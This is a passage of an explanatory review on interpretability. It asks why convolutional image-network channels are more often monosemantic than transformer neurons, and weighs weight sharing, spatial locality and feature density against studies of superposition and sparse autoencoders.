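# Weight sharing, spatial locality and feature density as explanations for monosemantic convolutional channels

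## Channels, neurons and superposition

Neural networks for images and text both turn their input into a long list of numbers at each layer. Researchers studying how a trained network works often begin by asking what makes a single entry in one of those lists go up. In convolutional networks, the standard design for image recognition from about 2012, many entries are high wherever the image contains one recognizable thing, such as a curve of a certain orientation or a dog's head. In language models, the comparable entries more often go up for several unrelated things. Of the three explanations proposed for this difference, two concern how a convolutional layer is wired, and one concerns the statistics of images and text.

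### A convolutional layer

A convolutional layer slides a small filter over a grid of numbers, for example a filter of 3×3 weights over a 14×14 grid. At each position, the layer multiplies each of the nine numbers under the filter by the corresponding weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a nonlinearity. This is usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

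Suppose the filter has 1s down its left column, 0s down the middle and −1s down the right, with a bias of zero. On a patch bright (1) on the left and dark (0) on the right, the sum is 3. On an evenly lit patch it is 0. On a patch dark on the left and bright on the right it is −3, which the ReLU turns into 0. So this filter detects one kind of vertical edge. If the layer first pads the grid with a border of zeros, the filter fits at all 14×14 = 196 positions and produces a grid of the same size. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016) sets out this arithmetic for every combination of sizes.

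A layer has many filters, and each filter together with its grid of outputs is a channel. A layer with C channels produces C numbers at each of the 196 positions, one per channel, and each of these numbers is a unit. People usually count a whole channel in a convolutional layer as one neuron, since all its units come from the same weights.

*Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced GoogLeNet, also known as InceptionV1, an image classifier used in much of the work on readable channels. Its layer 4a has a 14×14×512 output, which contains 100,352 units but only 512 neurons in the sense just given. Of the 512 channels, 208 come from 3×3 filters, each of which spans 96 input channels and so has 3×3×96 = 864 weights.

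The figure of 864 is small because of two restrictions, which are easy to run together. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, derives a convolution by starting from a layer in which every output has its own weight for every input and then imposing the restrictions one at a time. Weight sharing means that the same weights apply at every position. Spatial locality means that each unit takes input only from a small neighbourhood. For one output channel of the size found in layer 4a, with 96 input channels, the counts come out as follows (biases left out, padding counted as input for the 3×3 windows):

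| Input to each unit | Weights at different positions | Weights for one 14×14 output map |
|---|---|---|
| whole grid | separate | 3,687,936 |
| whole grid | shared | 69,984 |
| 3×3 window | separate | 169,344 |
| 3×3 window | shared | 864 |

The design with small windows and separate weights already exists and is called a locally connected layer. *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, recommends it when different parts of the image need different treatment. So an experimenter can, at least in principle, remove weight sharing and keep locality.

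A unit's receptive field is the region of the original image that can affect it, and this region grows with depth. Two stacked 3×3 filters cover 5×5 pixels, three cover 7×7, and layers that shrink the grid make the receptive field grow faster. "Small window" therefore describes early layers well but not late ones, where a unit may take input from most of the image.

### A transformer MLP layer

Current language models are mostly transformers, the architecture from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector per token, which the layers update in turn. Attention layers move information between tokens. MLP layers, short for multilayer perceptron, then process each token's vector separately:

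$$\text{FFN}(x) = \max(0,\, xW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2$$

In the original model, $x$ has 512 numbers. The matrix $W_1$ turns them into 2,048, the ReLU (the "max" in the formula) sets the negative ones to zero, and $W_2$ brings the result back down to 512. The 2,048 numbers in the middle are the neurons. The fourfold widening is still typical, according to *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026), though many later models replace the ReLU with a smoother function.

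The same $W_1$ and $W_2$ apply at every token, and Vaswani and colleagues describe the layer as "two convolutions with kernel size 1". For a text of 196 tokens, the MLP layer yields 2,048 neuron activations at each of 196 positions, which is the same kind of array as the output of layer 4a. A transformer MLP therefore also has weight sharing, and it has a kind of locality, since each neuron takes input from only one position. But the vector at that position includes information that the attention layers have brought in from elsewhere in the text, so the neuron's effective window can be very wide.

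### What a neuron responds to

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a left-facing curve, a floppy ear, or the use of "die" as the German article rather than the English verb. Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, the source of most of this vocabulary, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which allows arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". The second counts any property that humans understand, which excludes properties that a network has learned but humans have not discovered. The third counts any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They lean towards the third, though they admit that it is slightly circular.

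Researchers usually take a feature to be a direction in activation space, the space whose coordinates are the activations of a layer's neurons. If feature $i$ has direction $W_i$ and is present with strength $x_i$, the layer's activation vector is $\sum_i x_i W_i$. A feature corresponds to a single neuron only when its direction lies along one of the coordinate axes.

In some layers, individual coordinates have no special meaning. For example, a transformer might carry a 512-number vector for each token. If we rotate all these vectors and counter-rotate the weights that act on them, the model computes exactly what it did before, so the 37th coordinate is no more meaningful than any other direction. This doesn't work after a ReLU, because the ReLU acts on each coordinate separately and a rotation changes which numbers it sets to zero. A layer has a privileged basis when the architecture makes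 its coordinates special in this way. Convolutional channels and transformer MLP neurons both have one, so it is fair to compare them. A privileged basis encourages features to align with neurons but does not force them to.

A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to a single feature, as a curve detector does, and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard example of a polysemantic neuron, one that responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars, and paws. The simpler explanation is that the network uses one neuron to represent several features, though it's conceivable that these share some deep property no human has spotted.

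### Polysemanticity is an observation, superposition a hypothesis

Superposition means that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions for them. If a layer has 512 neurons and represents 2,000 features, some neurons must respond to more than one feature. Superposition is therefore one possible explanation for polysemantic neurons, but not the only one.

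Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, where feature A produces the activations (2, 1) and feature B produces (1, 2). Both neurons respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. But there are only as many features as dimensions, and the next layer can recover each feature exactly from the activations $n_1$ and $n_2$: A is $(2n_1 - n_2)/3$ and B is $(2n_2 - n_1)/3$. The features are not aligned with the neurons, but a change of coordinates would align each feature with its own axis. Under superposition there are more features than dimensions, so no change of coordinates can do this for every feature. Superposition can also occur where there are no neurons, for instance in a token vector without a privileged basis.

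Some evidence favours superposition over misalignment alone. In the softmax paper, Elhage and colleagues replaced the usual activation function in language models with one that weakens any pattern spread over many neurons. If misalignment were the only problem, the models should have been able to shift their features onto single neurons with little loss of performance. Instead they performed like ordinary models 30–50% smaller, until an extra normalisation step, which may have let superposition back in, restored their performance. Elhage and colleagues regard these results as moderate evidence, which seems about right, since a new activation function can also hurt a model for other reasons.

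### Five features in two dimensions

Superposition can occur with as few as two features in one dimension, stored as opposite directions, but five features in two dimensions show more of how it works. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to compress five numbers into two and then recover all five:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

When all five features were always active, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was active only a tenth of the time, the network stored all five, with their directions spaced like the corners of a pentagon.

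One can check by hand why the pentagon works for five equally important features. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart and the others 144°. Suppose only feature 1 is present, with strength 1, and every direction has length 1. To read a feature, the network takes the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's direction, which here is the cosine of the angle between them. The result is 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for each of its two neighbours and −0.81 for each of the other two. Those four features are absent, so their nonzero values are false signals, called interference.

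A purely linear network would pass them straight to its output. Their squares add up to 1.5, whereas leaving feature 1 out altogether would have cost only 1. Shortening the directions reduces the interference but weakens the true reading as well. At the best length the error, added up over the five features taken one at a time, is 3, exactly what it costs to store two features properly and drop three. So a linear network gains nothing by overlap. The general expression for the linear case in *Toy Models of Superposition* has the same two parts:

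$$L \sim \sum_i I_i\,(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2)^2 + \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(W_j\cdot W_i)^2$$

Here $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. The left-hand sum falls as the network represents more features, and the right-hand sum rises with every overlap, whether the interference is positive or negative.

The ReLU sets the readings of −0.81 to zero on its own. A negative bias pushes the readings of 0.31 below zero, so the ReLU removes those too. The bias also lowers the true reading, but the network can compensate by making the directions about 1.2 times as long. Feature 1, at full strength, then reads exactly 1 and the other four read 0. Recovery is imperfect at lower strengths (a feature present at 0.5 reads about 0.28), but the network has stored five features where a linear one could store two.

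This depends on the features being rare. If two features that are not neighbours, say 1 and 3, are both present at full strength, their vectors add up to one that points exactly along feature 2. The network then outputs 0.45 for feature 2, which is absent, and 0 for features 1 and 3. If each feature is independently active 10% of the time, two or more are active together in about 8% of cases. If each is active 1% of the time, this falls to about 0.1%.

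A feature's density is the fraction of cases in which it is active, and its sparsity is one minus its density. Density depends on what counts as a case. If a dog's head appears in one image in ten and covers 4 of the 196 positions when it does, its density is 10% per image and 0.2% per position. For text, the natural count is per token, and some densities are tiny. "Toy Models of Superposition" suggests that its authors' names, which language models do know, probably make up well under one token in a million. Superposition pressure is the amount by which packing in an extra feature would reduce a network's loss, minus the amount by which the resulting interference would increase it. It depends on density and on the feature count, which is the number of features worth representing compared with the number of neurons available.

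Inspecting neurons one by one does not reveal features in superposition, so researchers commonly look for them with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a wider set of numbers, called latents, of which only a few may be active at once. For the pentagon, a sparse autoencoder would take the two stored numbers as input and, if training went well, end up with five latents, one per feature. In layer 4a, it would take the 512 numbers at one position and might have several thousand latents. The latents are only estimates of the true features. Before this kind of decomposition was in wide use, Elhage and colleagues warned that one does not know in advance how many features to look for.

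### Three explanations and what each would have to show

The weight-sharing explanation is that a convolution applies each channel at every position of every image, so a channel with two meanings would cause confusion in many places at once, and training puts the meanings in separate channels. The spatial-locality explanation is that only a limited variety of patterns fits into a small window, so a layer has few enough features to give each its own channel. The feature-density explanation is that images contain fewer low-level features than text and contain each more often, so overlapping features would interfere with each other too often for the overlap to be worthwhile.

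Weight sharing can account for the difference between convolutional channels and language-model neurons only if the harm from interference grows faster with the number of positions than the benefit of an extra feature, since a channel that operates at 196 positions increases both. It would also have to be explained why the same thing doesn't happen in a transformer MLP, which reuses its weights at every token. Locality would have to reduce the number of features worth representing by enough to outweigh a side effect that favors superposition, which is that a given feature appears less often in a small window than in a whole image. If locality is the explanation, channels should also get harder to read as receptive fields grow. The density explanation requires measurements of feature count and density for images and text in comparable units, and readability would have to change with the data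 when the architecture stays the same.

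## How readable convolutional channels are, compared with language-model neurons

Much of what people believe about readable convolutional channels comes from one network, InceptionV1, which a team at OpenAI tried to explain channel by channel around 2020. *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020) reports that the team understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, with about 80% coverage in "early vision", the first five layers.

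Those layers have 64, 64, 192, 256 and 480 channels, or 1,056 in total. If coverage means the share of channels explained, the team had explained about 845 of them. That leaves about 2,155 explained channels among the roughly 8,900 in the rest of the network, or 24%. Part of the drop is probably because the team studied the later layers less, since its published work concentrated on the early ones. Even so, the popular view that channels are readable fits the early layers much better than the rest of the network.

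### The first five layers of InceptionV1

The team sorted the early channels into families. In the first layer, most channels are either Gabor filters, which respond to an edge at a particular angle, or color-contrast detectors, which respond where one color meets a nearly opposite one. The second layer adds channels that respond to an edge at a given angle regardless of which side is darker. About a quarter of the third layer's channels detect lines, and others detect tiny curves and corners. The fourth layer has channels for larger curves, triangles and small circles. The fifth layer, just before layer 4a, has channels for spirals, parted fur, crude heads and the boundaries between objects.

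To decide what a channel responds to, the team looked at images that activated it to different degrees and at feature visualizations, which are synthetic images optimized to activate a channel as strongly as possible. They also examined the weights, a check that doesn't depend on anyone's impression of a set of pictures. For example, one fourth-layer channel responds to images without color, and almost all of its large weights are negative connections from color detectors, so it is active roughly when none of those detectors is.

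The survey was far from a controlled measurement, though. The team wrote whole articles about some channels but spent only a few minutes on many others, and it described some of the families as categories of convenience. Many channels in the fifth layer seemed to be partway to detecting animal body parts but still responded to many other things.

### Whether curve detectors have a second function

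The best-studied channels in these layers are ten curve detectors in the fifth layer, 3b. Each responds to curves at one orientation, over a wide range of sizes and regardless of color or texture. A channel could respond to other things when weakly active even if the images that activate it most strongly all show curves, so researchers examined the whole activation range of one detector, channel 379.

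This channel is active in 11% of cases. One member of the team sorted over 800 images by eye, with equal numbers from each band of activation, without seeing the activations. He grouped them into curves at the right orientation, imperfect curves, curves at a clearly different orientation, and images with no curve. The strongly activating images were overwhelmingly curves. But weak activations are far more common than strong ones, and many of the weakly activating images fell into the other groups. When the team weighted each activation by its size and frequency, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the channel's total output.

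The team attributes most of the other 45% to faint curves missed during labelling. They traced which channels in the previous layer had driven the response and found a subtle curve in many of the images labelled as unrelated. Tests with artificial drawings also suggested that the channel responds to curves. Drawn curves raised its activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above average, and angles activated it most when their shape was closest to the right curve. The team concluded that any second function would have to be rare.

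That seems right for this channel, although the people who proposed the function also did the labeling and explained the exceptions. Olah's slides describe a different check, in which the team wrote a small program that filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers by hand, and the result contained curve detectors. So monosemantic channels exist, but this work doesn't show how common they are, since the team picked curve detectors partly because they were easy to study.

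### Channels with several meanings

*Zoom In*, by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, first described the cat-and-car neuron mentioned earlier, as part of the same research on InceptionV1. The textbook example of a polysemantic neuron is therefore a convolutional channel, which uses the same weights at every position.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) were more skeptical still in an earlier paper, *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They compared individual units in the high layers with random linear combinations of those units (arbitrary directions in activation space) and found no difference under various methods of analysis. They suggested that the space as a whole carries the meaning, rather than the individual units.

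Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, found something similar in the last hidden layers of an image classifier, where units tended to respond to a variety of concepts. Optimizing an image for one unit kept producing a hybrid of a yellow dog and a bathtub. These layers are fully connected, so each unit takes input from the whole previous layer and has its own weights. They differ from early convolutional layers in both wiring and depth, and the result doesn't show which of the two matters.

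### Network Dissection and rotated bases

Network Dissection replaced researchers' visual judgments of channels with a comparison against labeled images. People first outline the objects, parts, textures and so on in each image. The method then marks the region where a channel is highly active and measures its overlap with each labeled region. Suppose a channel is highly active at 20 positions, a dog's head covers 24, and 12 positions are in both. The union contains 32 positions, so the overlap score (intersection over union) is 12/32, or 0.375. A channel that scores well enough on some concept across the whole dataset counts as a detector for that concept.

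*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) used this score to revisit the claim from 2013. Randomly rotating the coordinates of activation space removes no information. It should yield about as many concept detectors as before if readable directions are common in that space, but many fewer if training has aligned concepts with individual channels. Rotating the activations of AlexNet, a convolutional classifier from 2012, significantly reduced interpretability. For most concepts, the best single channel was also a better match than the best direction in the rotated basis.

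This is strong evidence that channels are special directions, at least in the layers tested. It is compatible with the 2013 result if people who look only at the images that most activate a direction can find a common theme for almost any direction. It is harder for a direction to score well against labeled regions. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) later reported many interpretable units in supervised and unsupervised models that were then state of the art.

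But a channel can be more interpretable than a random direction and still be polysemantic. Network Dissection tests whether a channel matches some concept, so it could classify the cat-and-car neuron as a cat detector. It can also find only the concepts its labels cover. In the OpenAI team's comparison with its own survey, the method had classified a layer 3b channel that seemed to detect left-facing whiskers as a cat detector, and several obvious curve and boundary detectors as weak object detectors.

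### Hidden features in the early layers

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to the five surveyed layers. The ten known curve detectors had left gaps where no channel responded to a curve's orientation. Gorton trained SAEs with two to eight times as many latents as inputs and tested the latents on drawn curves. Some latents matched the known curve detectors, and others responded to orientations in the gaps. The network had evidently been representing curves at those orientations across several channels.

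The SAEs also split channels that the OpenAI team had struggled with in its survey. They split one second-layer channel, which the team had been unable to categorize, into features for brightness gradients at various angles, color contrast and edges. Another channel, in layer 3b, had looked like a boundary detector that responded more strongly when one side was fur. The SAEs split it into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur.

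The most telling example is a "double curve" channel, which responds to curves at two very different orientations. The SAE produced one latent for each orientation and a third that still responded to both. When Gorton increased the penalty on latent activity, the third latent shrank and the two single-orientation latents grew. This fits superposition, but a stronger penalty favors such splits anyway. Checking whether the next layer treats the two curves differently would be a useful further test. The paper, which Gorton calls a very early report, offers its examples as illustrations and doesn't estimate how many channels are polysemantic. It does show that examining channels one at a time misses some features in the first five layers.

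### A test with human participants

*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) reports three online experiments, with 481 participants in total, on how well people can read convolutional channels. The experiments used 80 channels sampled across the layers of each of two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a channel and nine that hardly activated it, and chose which of two new images belonged with the strongly activating set. A participant who guessed would be right 50% of the time.

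Other participants did the same task with directions from a learned dictionary. For each channel, Colin and colleagues took the 300 images that activated it most and used non-negative matrix factorization to approximate the layer's activations as sums of ten non-negative directions. They kept the direction that was most often the strongest in those images.

In the first experiment, participants could sometimes succeed just by noticing that only one set of images showed monkeys. In the second and third, Colin and colleagues therefore matched the contrast images by category as closely as they could, but they say this only partly solved the problem.

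| Experiment | Network | Correct with channels | Correct with dictionary directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | ResNet50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| II (categories matched) | ResNet50 | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| III (categories matched) | VGG16 | 77.1% | 81.5% |

If participants answer correctly when they recognize the pattern and guess when they don't, a score of 76.2% means that they recognized it in roughly 52% of trials, and 85.1% means roughly 70%. So participants recognized the pattern in about half of the trials with ResNet50 channels, even though the images came from the very top of each channel's range.

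The dictionary's advantage grew with depth because scores for dictionary directions rose in both networks (correlations of 0.35 and 0.38), while scores for channels showed no significant trend. This counts against the simple claim that channels become less readable in later layers. The drop from 80% to 24% in InceptionV1 supports that claim, but it reflects effort as well as readability. Later channels may have one dominant meaning at the top of their activation range and others at lower activations, which this experiment didn't test.

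Colin and colleagues attribute the dictionary's advantage to superposition. They also found that dictionary directions were spread over more channels in ResNet50 than in VGG16, and took this as a sign of more superposition in ResNet50. It might be, but ten directions per channel can't show that a layer has more features than channels. Features that are merely misaligned with the channels would give the same result.

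### Automated explanations of language-model neurons

The largest survey of language-model neurons is automated. In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL (48 layers of 6,400). *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure. GPT-2 XL first processes 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens each. For each neuron, GPT-4 gets the five excerpts with the highest activations and writes a short description. A simulator, also GPT-4, then uses only the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token of new excerpts. The description's score is based on the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

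The vast majority of explanations scored poorly. About 5,200, or 1.7%, captured more than half of the variance in a neuron's activations, and explanations for more than 1,000 neurons scored at least 0.8. When Lee and colleagues reran the procedure on randomly chosen neurons with a weaker simulator, the average score was about 0.12. None of their alternative prompts raised it much when GPT-4 wrote the explanations.

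The 98% figure does not establish that those GPT-2 neurons are polysemantic, because GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did, and a neuron might represent a single concept that has no short description. An explanation can also describe the input correctly without identifying the neuron's function. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on periods, whose function might be to signal that the next word needs a capital letter or to count sentences.

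High-scoring explanations of neurons aren't fully reliable. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether neurons activate on all and only the text that fits their explanation. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates, and interventions gave little evidence that the neurons played the causal role described.

Direct comparisons with SAE latents avoid some of these problems, because the same judge scores both. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), the recent version of a 2024 study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, compared 100 random latents with 100 random MLP neurons and found the neurons significantly less interpretable. In a manual check of 50 of each, the neurons typically activated in several unrelated contexts. Up to 2024, this was the standard view of neurons in language models.

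### Newer work on circuits made of neurons

Since 2025 several groups have challenged it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B that produce the right verb form for a subject ("the parents are", "the parent is"). A circuit here is a small set of units that accounts for a model's behavior on some task. To test a circuit, they set every unit outside it to its average activation and checked whether the model still gave the right verb a higher probability than the wrong one.

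Earlier comparisons favored SAE latents partly because they used the MLP layer's output vector, which has no privileged basis, instead of the neurons. Switching to the neurons made circuits about 100 times smaller. With a better method for estimating each neuron's effect, about 200 neurons reproduced the behavior almost perfectly, on par with SAE latents.

They also traced how the chat version of the model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Of 257 neurons with a large effect, they picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the six groups, scaling the activations up or down changed the model's top answer in the expected way. Changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions.

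A small circuit doesn't require monosemantic neurons, however. A neuron that responded to state capitals, soil chemistry and French verbs would look single-purpose in a test with only questions about capitals. One neuron in the "say Austin" group has the automatic description "words ending in 'un'", which doesn't suggest that it is dedicated to Austin. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) found that the same sets of neurons contribute to several features, because the model combines groups of neurons additively to represent more specific concepts.

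Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, come closest to measuring what is in dispute. A transcoder resembles an SAE but learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. In recent models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers and can be strongly positive or negative, so Shabalin and Piotrowski counted each neuron as two units, one per sign. They tested how well a judge could tell the examples that activate a unit from other examples. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the judge did about as well with neurons as with transcoder latents when the examples came from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse with neurons when the examples came from the whole activation range. A neuron's weaker activations often fell into several clusters, each coherent.

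They also found that many transcoder latents are copies of single neurons. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, these copies accounted for 58% to 83% of all latent activity, with the highest share in the largest model. In the same layer of Gemma 3 4B, the typical latent was active only about a third as often as the neuron it matched. One would expect this if a neuron has one main meaning at high activation and others at lower activation.

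This finding has two limits that matter for the comparison with images. Neuron-like latents were rare in the early layers, and Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that early neurons may be more polysemantic. Very specific features also mostly lacked a neuron of their own. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder latent was active on the phrase 75.6% of the time, while the best neuron was almost never active on it.

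The early-layer result seems to conflict with the finding that GPT-2's 1,000 best-explained neurons were mostly in early layers, but the two studies measured different things. Some early neurons respond to particular words or phrases and are easy to describe, and a layer can contain a thousand such neurons and still be polysemantic overall.

### Why the two sides are hard to compare

These results can't be compared directly because they measure different things. The 76% for a ResNet50 channel is the share of correct choices between two images, where guessing gives 50%, while the 0.12 for a GPT-2 neuron is a correlation over tokens, where guessing gives zero. The 80% for early vision is a research team's judgment of its own progress. As a rough comparison, the same team's figure for InceptionV1 as a whole, 30%, is no higher than the roughly 35% of neurons that raters found readable in an ordinary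 transformer.

The choice of examples probably matters more than the scale. Colin and colleagues drew each channel's images from the 150 that activated it most, which may miss a second meaning that appears only at lower activations. Neurons in Gemma also look monosemantic at their highest activations. Comparing top images for channels with randomly chosen activations for neurons would therefore make channels look much more readable, even if both kinds of unit behaved the same way. The work on channel 379 covers the full range of activations, so it is better evidence than many galleries of top images, but it covers only one channel.

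Pictures are also easier to read than text. People can see that nine images share a diagonal stripe without putting it into words. To explain a language-model neuron, GPT-4 had to find what five passages had in common and express it in a short sentence that another model could use. Channels in early vision layers are also only a few steps from the pixels, so researchers can check a guess against the weights. This is harder in an early language-model layer, where the corresponding steps run through attention and vectors without a privileged basis.

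A fair test would sample from the whole activation range of both convolutional channels and language-model neurons, show image crops and text passages of limited size, and give both to the same judge. This seems technically feasible, since researchers have already applied the simulation test, which was invented for text, to neurons in image networks. A common test would also need a single standard for when two meanings count as unrelated. The channel for boundaries with fur on one side is polysemantic under a strict standard but not under a loose one. Applying the strict standard to text and the loose one to images would make convolutional channels look more monosemantic even if there were no real difference.

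### The contrast that remains

Researchers could satisfactorily describe about four in five channels in the first five layers of InceptionV1, usually as simple visual patterns, and the description of the channel they examined most closely held over most of its activation range. Language models have readable neurons too, and in late layers the strongest activations of many neurons have a single meaning. But over their whole range these neurons typically respond to several things, and early layers have few neurons that match the features transcoders find. Later convolutional layers contain both dog-head detectors and a neuron that responds to both cats and cars, and no measurement so far establishes that channels in these layers are more monosemantic than language-model neurons. The difference to explain is therefore mainly between the early layers of the two kinds of model, and it is one of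 degree, since SAEs find features in early vision layers that no single channel shows.

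## Weight sharing: one channel for every position

Weight sharing suggests a simple counting argument for why convolutional channels are readable:

1. A useful pattern can occur at any position.
2. Without weight sharing, the same pattern at two positions is two things to learn.
3. With weight sharing, one channel detects the pattern at every position.
4. So fewer features compete for each neuron in a convolutional layer, and each feature is more likely to get a neuron to itself.

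Suppose there are 20 types of edge and a 14×14 grid. A fully connected layer, which has no weight sharing, would have to represent 20 × 196 = 3,920 features, such as "vertical edge in the third row, fifth column". With 512 neurons, that is almost eight features per neuron. A convolutional layer needs only 20 channels, so one with 512 has 492 to spare.

Nobody seems to have published this argument in full, so it is best treated as an inference from what researchers have written. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) come closest in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*. They write that the first layer of a fully connected network trained on images learns the same edge filters repeatedly at different positions, and that convolution mostly removes the need for this. They also say that having one neuron per feature, instead of tens of thousands of translated copies, makes a network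 far easier to study. But they don't claim that it leaves fewer features to represent per neuron.

### Learning the same pattern in many places

Fully connected networks can learn translated copies of a filter, but they don't always do so. Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, trained a network with 100 hidden neurons on synthetic images of 28×28 pixels. The images showed random light and dark blotches with the same statistics at every position, and the network had to tell images with larger blotches from images with smaller ones. To measure how far each neuron had specialized in one place, they computed the inverse participation ratio of its weights:

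$$\text{IPR}(w) = \frac{\sum_i w_i^4}{\left(\sum_i w_i^2\right)^2}$$

The ratio is 1 if a single pixel has all the weight and 1/784 if all 784 pixels have equal weight. After training, about half of the neurons had a high ratio, with their large weights confined to one small region. In further runs, these regions together covered the image. In a one-dimensional version of the task, the filters closely resembled those of a convolutional network.

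The other half of the neurons developed wave-like patterns spanning the whole image. When Ingrosso and Goldt switched to blurrier images, with the same correlations between pairs of pixels but no sharp edges, none of the neurons became local. They also note that earlier attempts to get convolution-like filters from fully connected classifiers had failed without special regularization. So the claim that such networks learn the same filter repeatedly is probably too general.

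Even where copies do appear, a network may not need one at every position. The 100 neurons in this experiment were too few to place a copy at each of the 784 positions. Gregor and LeCun (2010), in *Emergence of Complex-Like Cells in a Temporal Product Network*, argue that convolution applies many filters more often than necessary, since a filter for broad, smooth patterns probably works just as well at every second pixel or at wider gaps. If every second position in each direction is enough, the 196 positions in the example shrink to 49 and the 3,920 features to 980, which is still about two features for each of 512 neurons.

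The premise that copies are separate things to learn has firmer support. In *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks*, Lahoti, Karp and colleagues (2024) analyzed a task in which each input consists of $k$ patches of $d$ numbers. One patch, chosen at random, contains a fixed pattern or its negative, and every patch contains noise. The network has to determine the pattern's sign without knowing in advance what the pattern is or where it will appear.

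They compared three networks with $k$ hidden units each. In the formulas below, $x$ is the whole input, $x^{(i)}$ is its $i$-th patch, and $\phi$ is a nonlinearity that sets small values to zero. The last column leaves out constants, logarithmic factors and the noise level.

| Network | Output | Weights | Training examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | $\sum_i \phi(w_i^{T}x)$ | $k^2d$ | at least $k^2d$ |
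| Locally connected | $\sum_i \phi(w_i^{T}x^{(i)})$ | $kd$ | at least $kd$, at most $k(k+d)$ |
| Convolutional | $\sum_i \phi(w^{T}x^{(i)})$ | $d$ | at most $k+d$ |

For 196 patches of 864 numbers, the formulas give about 33 million examples for the fully connected network, at least 169,000 for the locally connected one and about 1,060 for the convolutional one. Because the formulas omit some factors, these figures are useful only for comparison. Learning the pattern in 195 patches does not help the locally connected network learn the weights for the 196th, so it must learn each patch's weights from a small share of the examples. The fully connected network must also learn which inputs belong to the same patch.

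These bounds apply to gradient descent and similar training methods, which start without favoring any arrangement of the inputs. The advantage of sharing also depends on the pattern being able to appear at different positions. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2020), in *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks*, studied a different local-pattern task and found that locally connected networks could learn it as well as convolutional ones. Lahoti and colleagues point out that this task has no translation invariance.

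All of this concerns how many examples a network needs, not how readable its units are. The task has only one pattern, so no unit has to represent more than one feature. With enough examples, a locally connected network learns 196 detectors for the same pattern, each as monosemantic as the convolutional network's single filter.

### Channels that depend on position

A convolutional filter is the same at every position, but its channel may still behave differently across the grid. Near the border, the filter's input includes padding, and after several layers this can affect units far from the border.

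Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, tested whether channels carry information about position. They placed a small photograph in one cell of an otherwise black grid, passed the image through a convolutional network and averaged each channel over all positions. If channels responded identically everywhere, these averages would be the same wherever the photograph was. A network trained to locate the photograph from these averages identified the correct cell 100% of the time, even on a 7×7 grid. They could also recover the location from a ResNet-18 trained only to classify ordinary images, with its weights kept fixed. Earlier work had traced much of the position information in convolutional networks to padding with zeros, but two other kinds of padding also gave 100% in this experiment.

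They then looked for position-dependent channels in a network that labels every pixel of a street scene. They ranked its 2,048 channels by how much their averages changed when they mirrored the image. Removing the top 100 lowered the network's score (the average overlap between predicted and correct regions) from 74.0% to 71.9%, while removing 100 random channels lowered it only to 73.4%.

This ranking is a doubtful measure of position. Mirroring an image also reverses the direction in which things face, so a channel for left-facing heads would change a great deal even if it worked identically at every position. Islam and colleagues repeated the ranking with mirrored filters, but this has the same problem, because mirroring every filter has nearly the same effect on a channel's average as mirroring the image. They also ran a somewhat better test, in which they selected channels that responded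 more to pedestrians on the left and others that responded more to pedestrians on the right, and measured performance on the left half of the image. Removing ten "left" channels lowered the score by 0.6 points, compared with 0.08 for ten "right" channels.

So convolutional networks have some place-specific features, and they have more to represent than 20 edge types. Weight sharing doesn't always remove position from what a channel represents. A channel for a place-specific feature can still be monosemantic, since "pedestrian on the left" is one recognizable thing.

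### Counting units instead of channels

The comparison by Lahoti and colleagues shows a more serious problem for the argument. All three of their networks have the same number of hidden units. Weight sharing reduces the number of weights.

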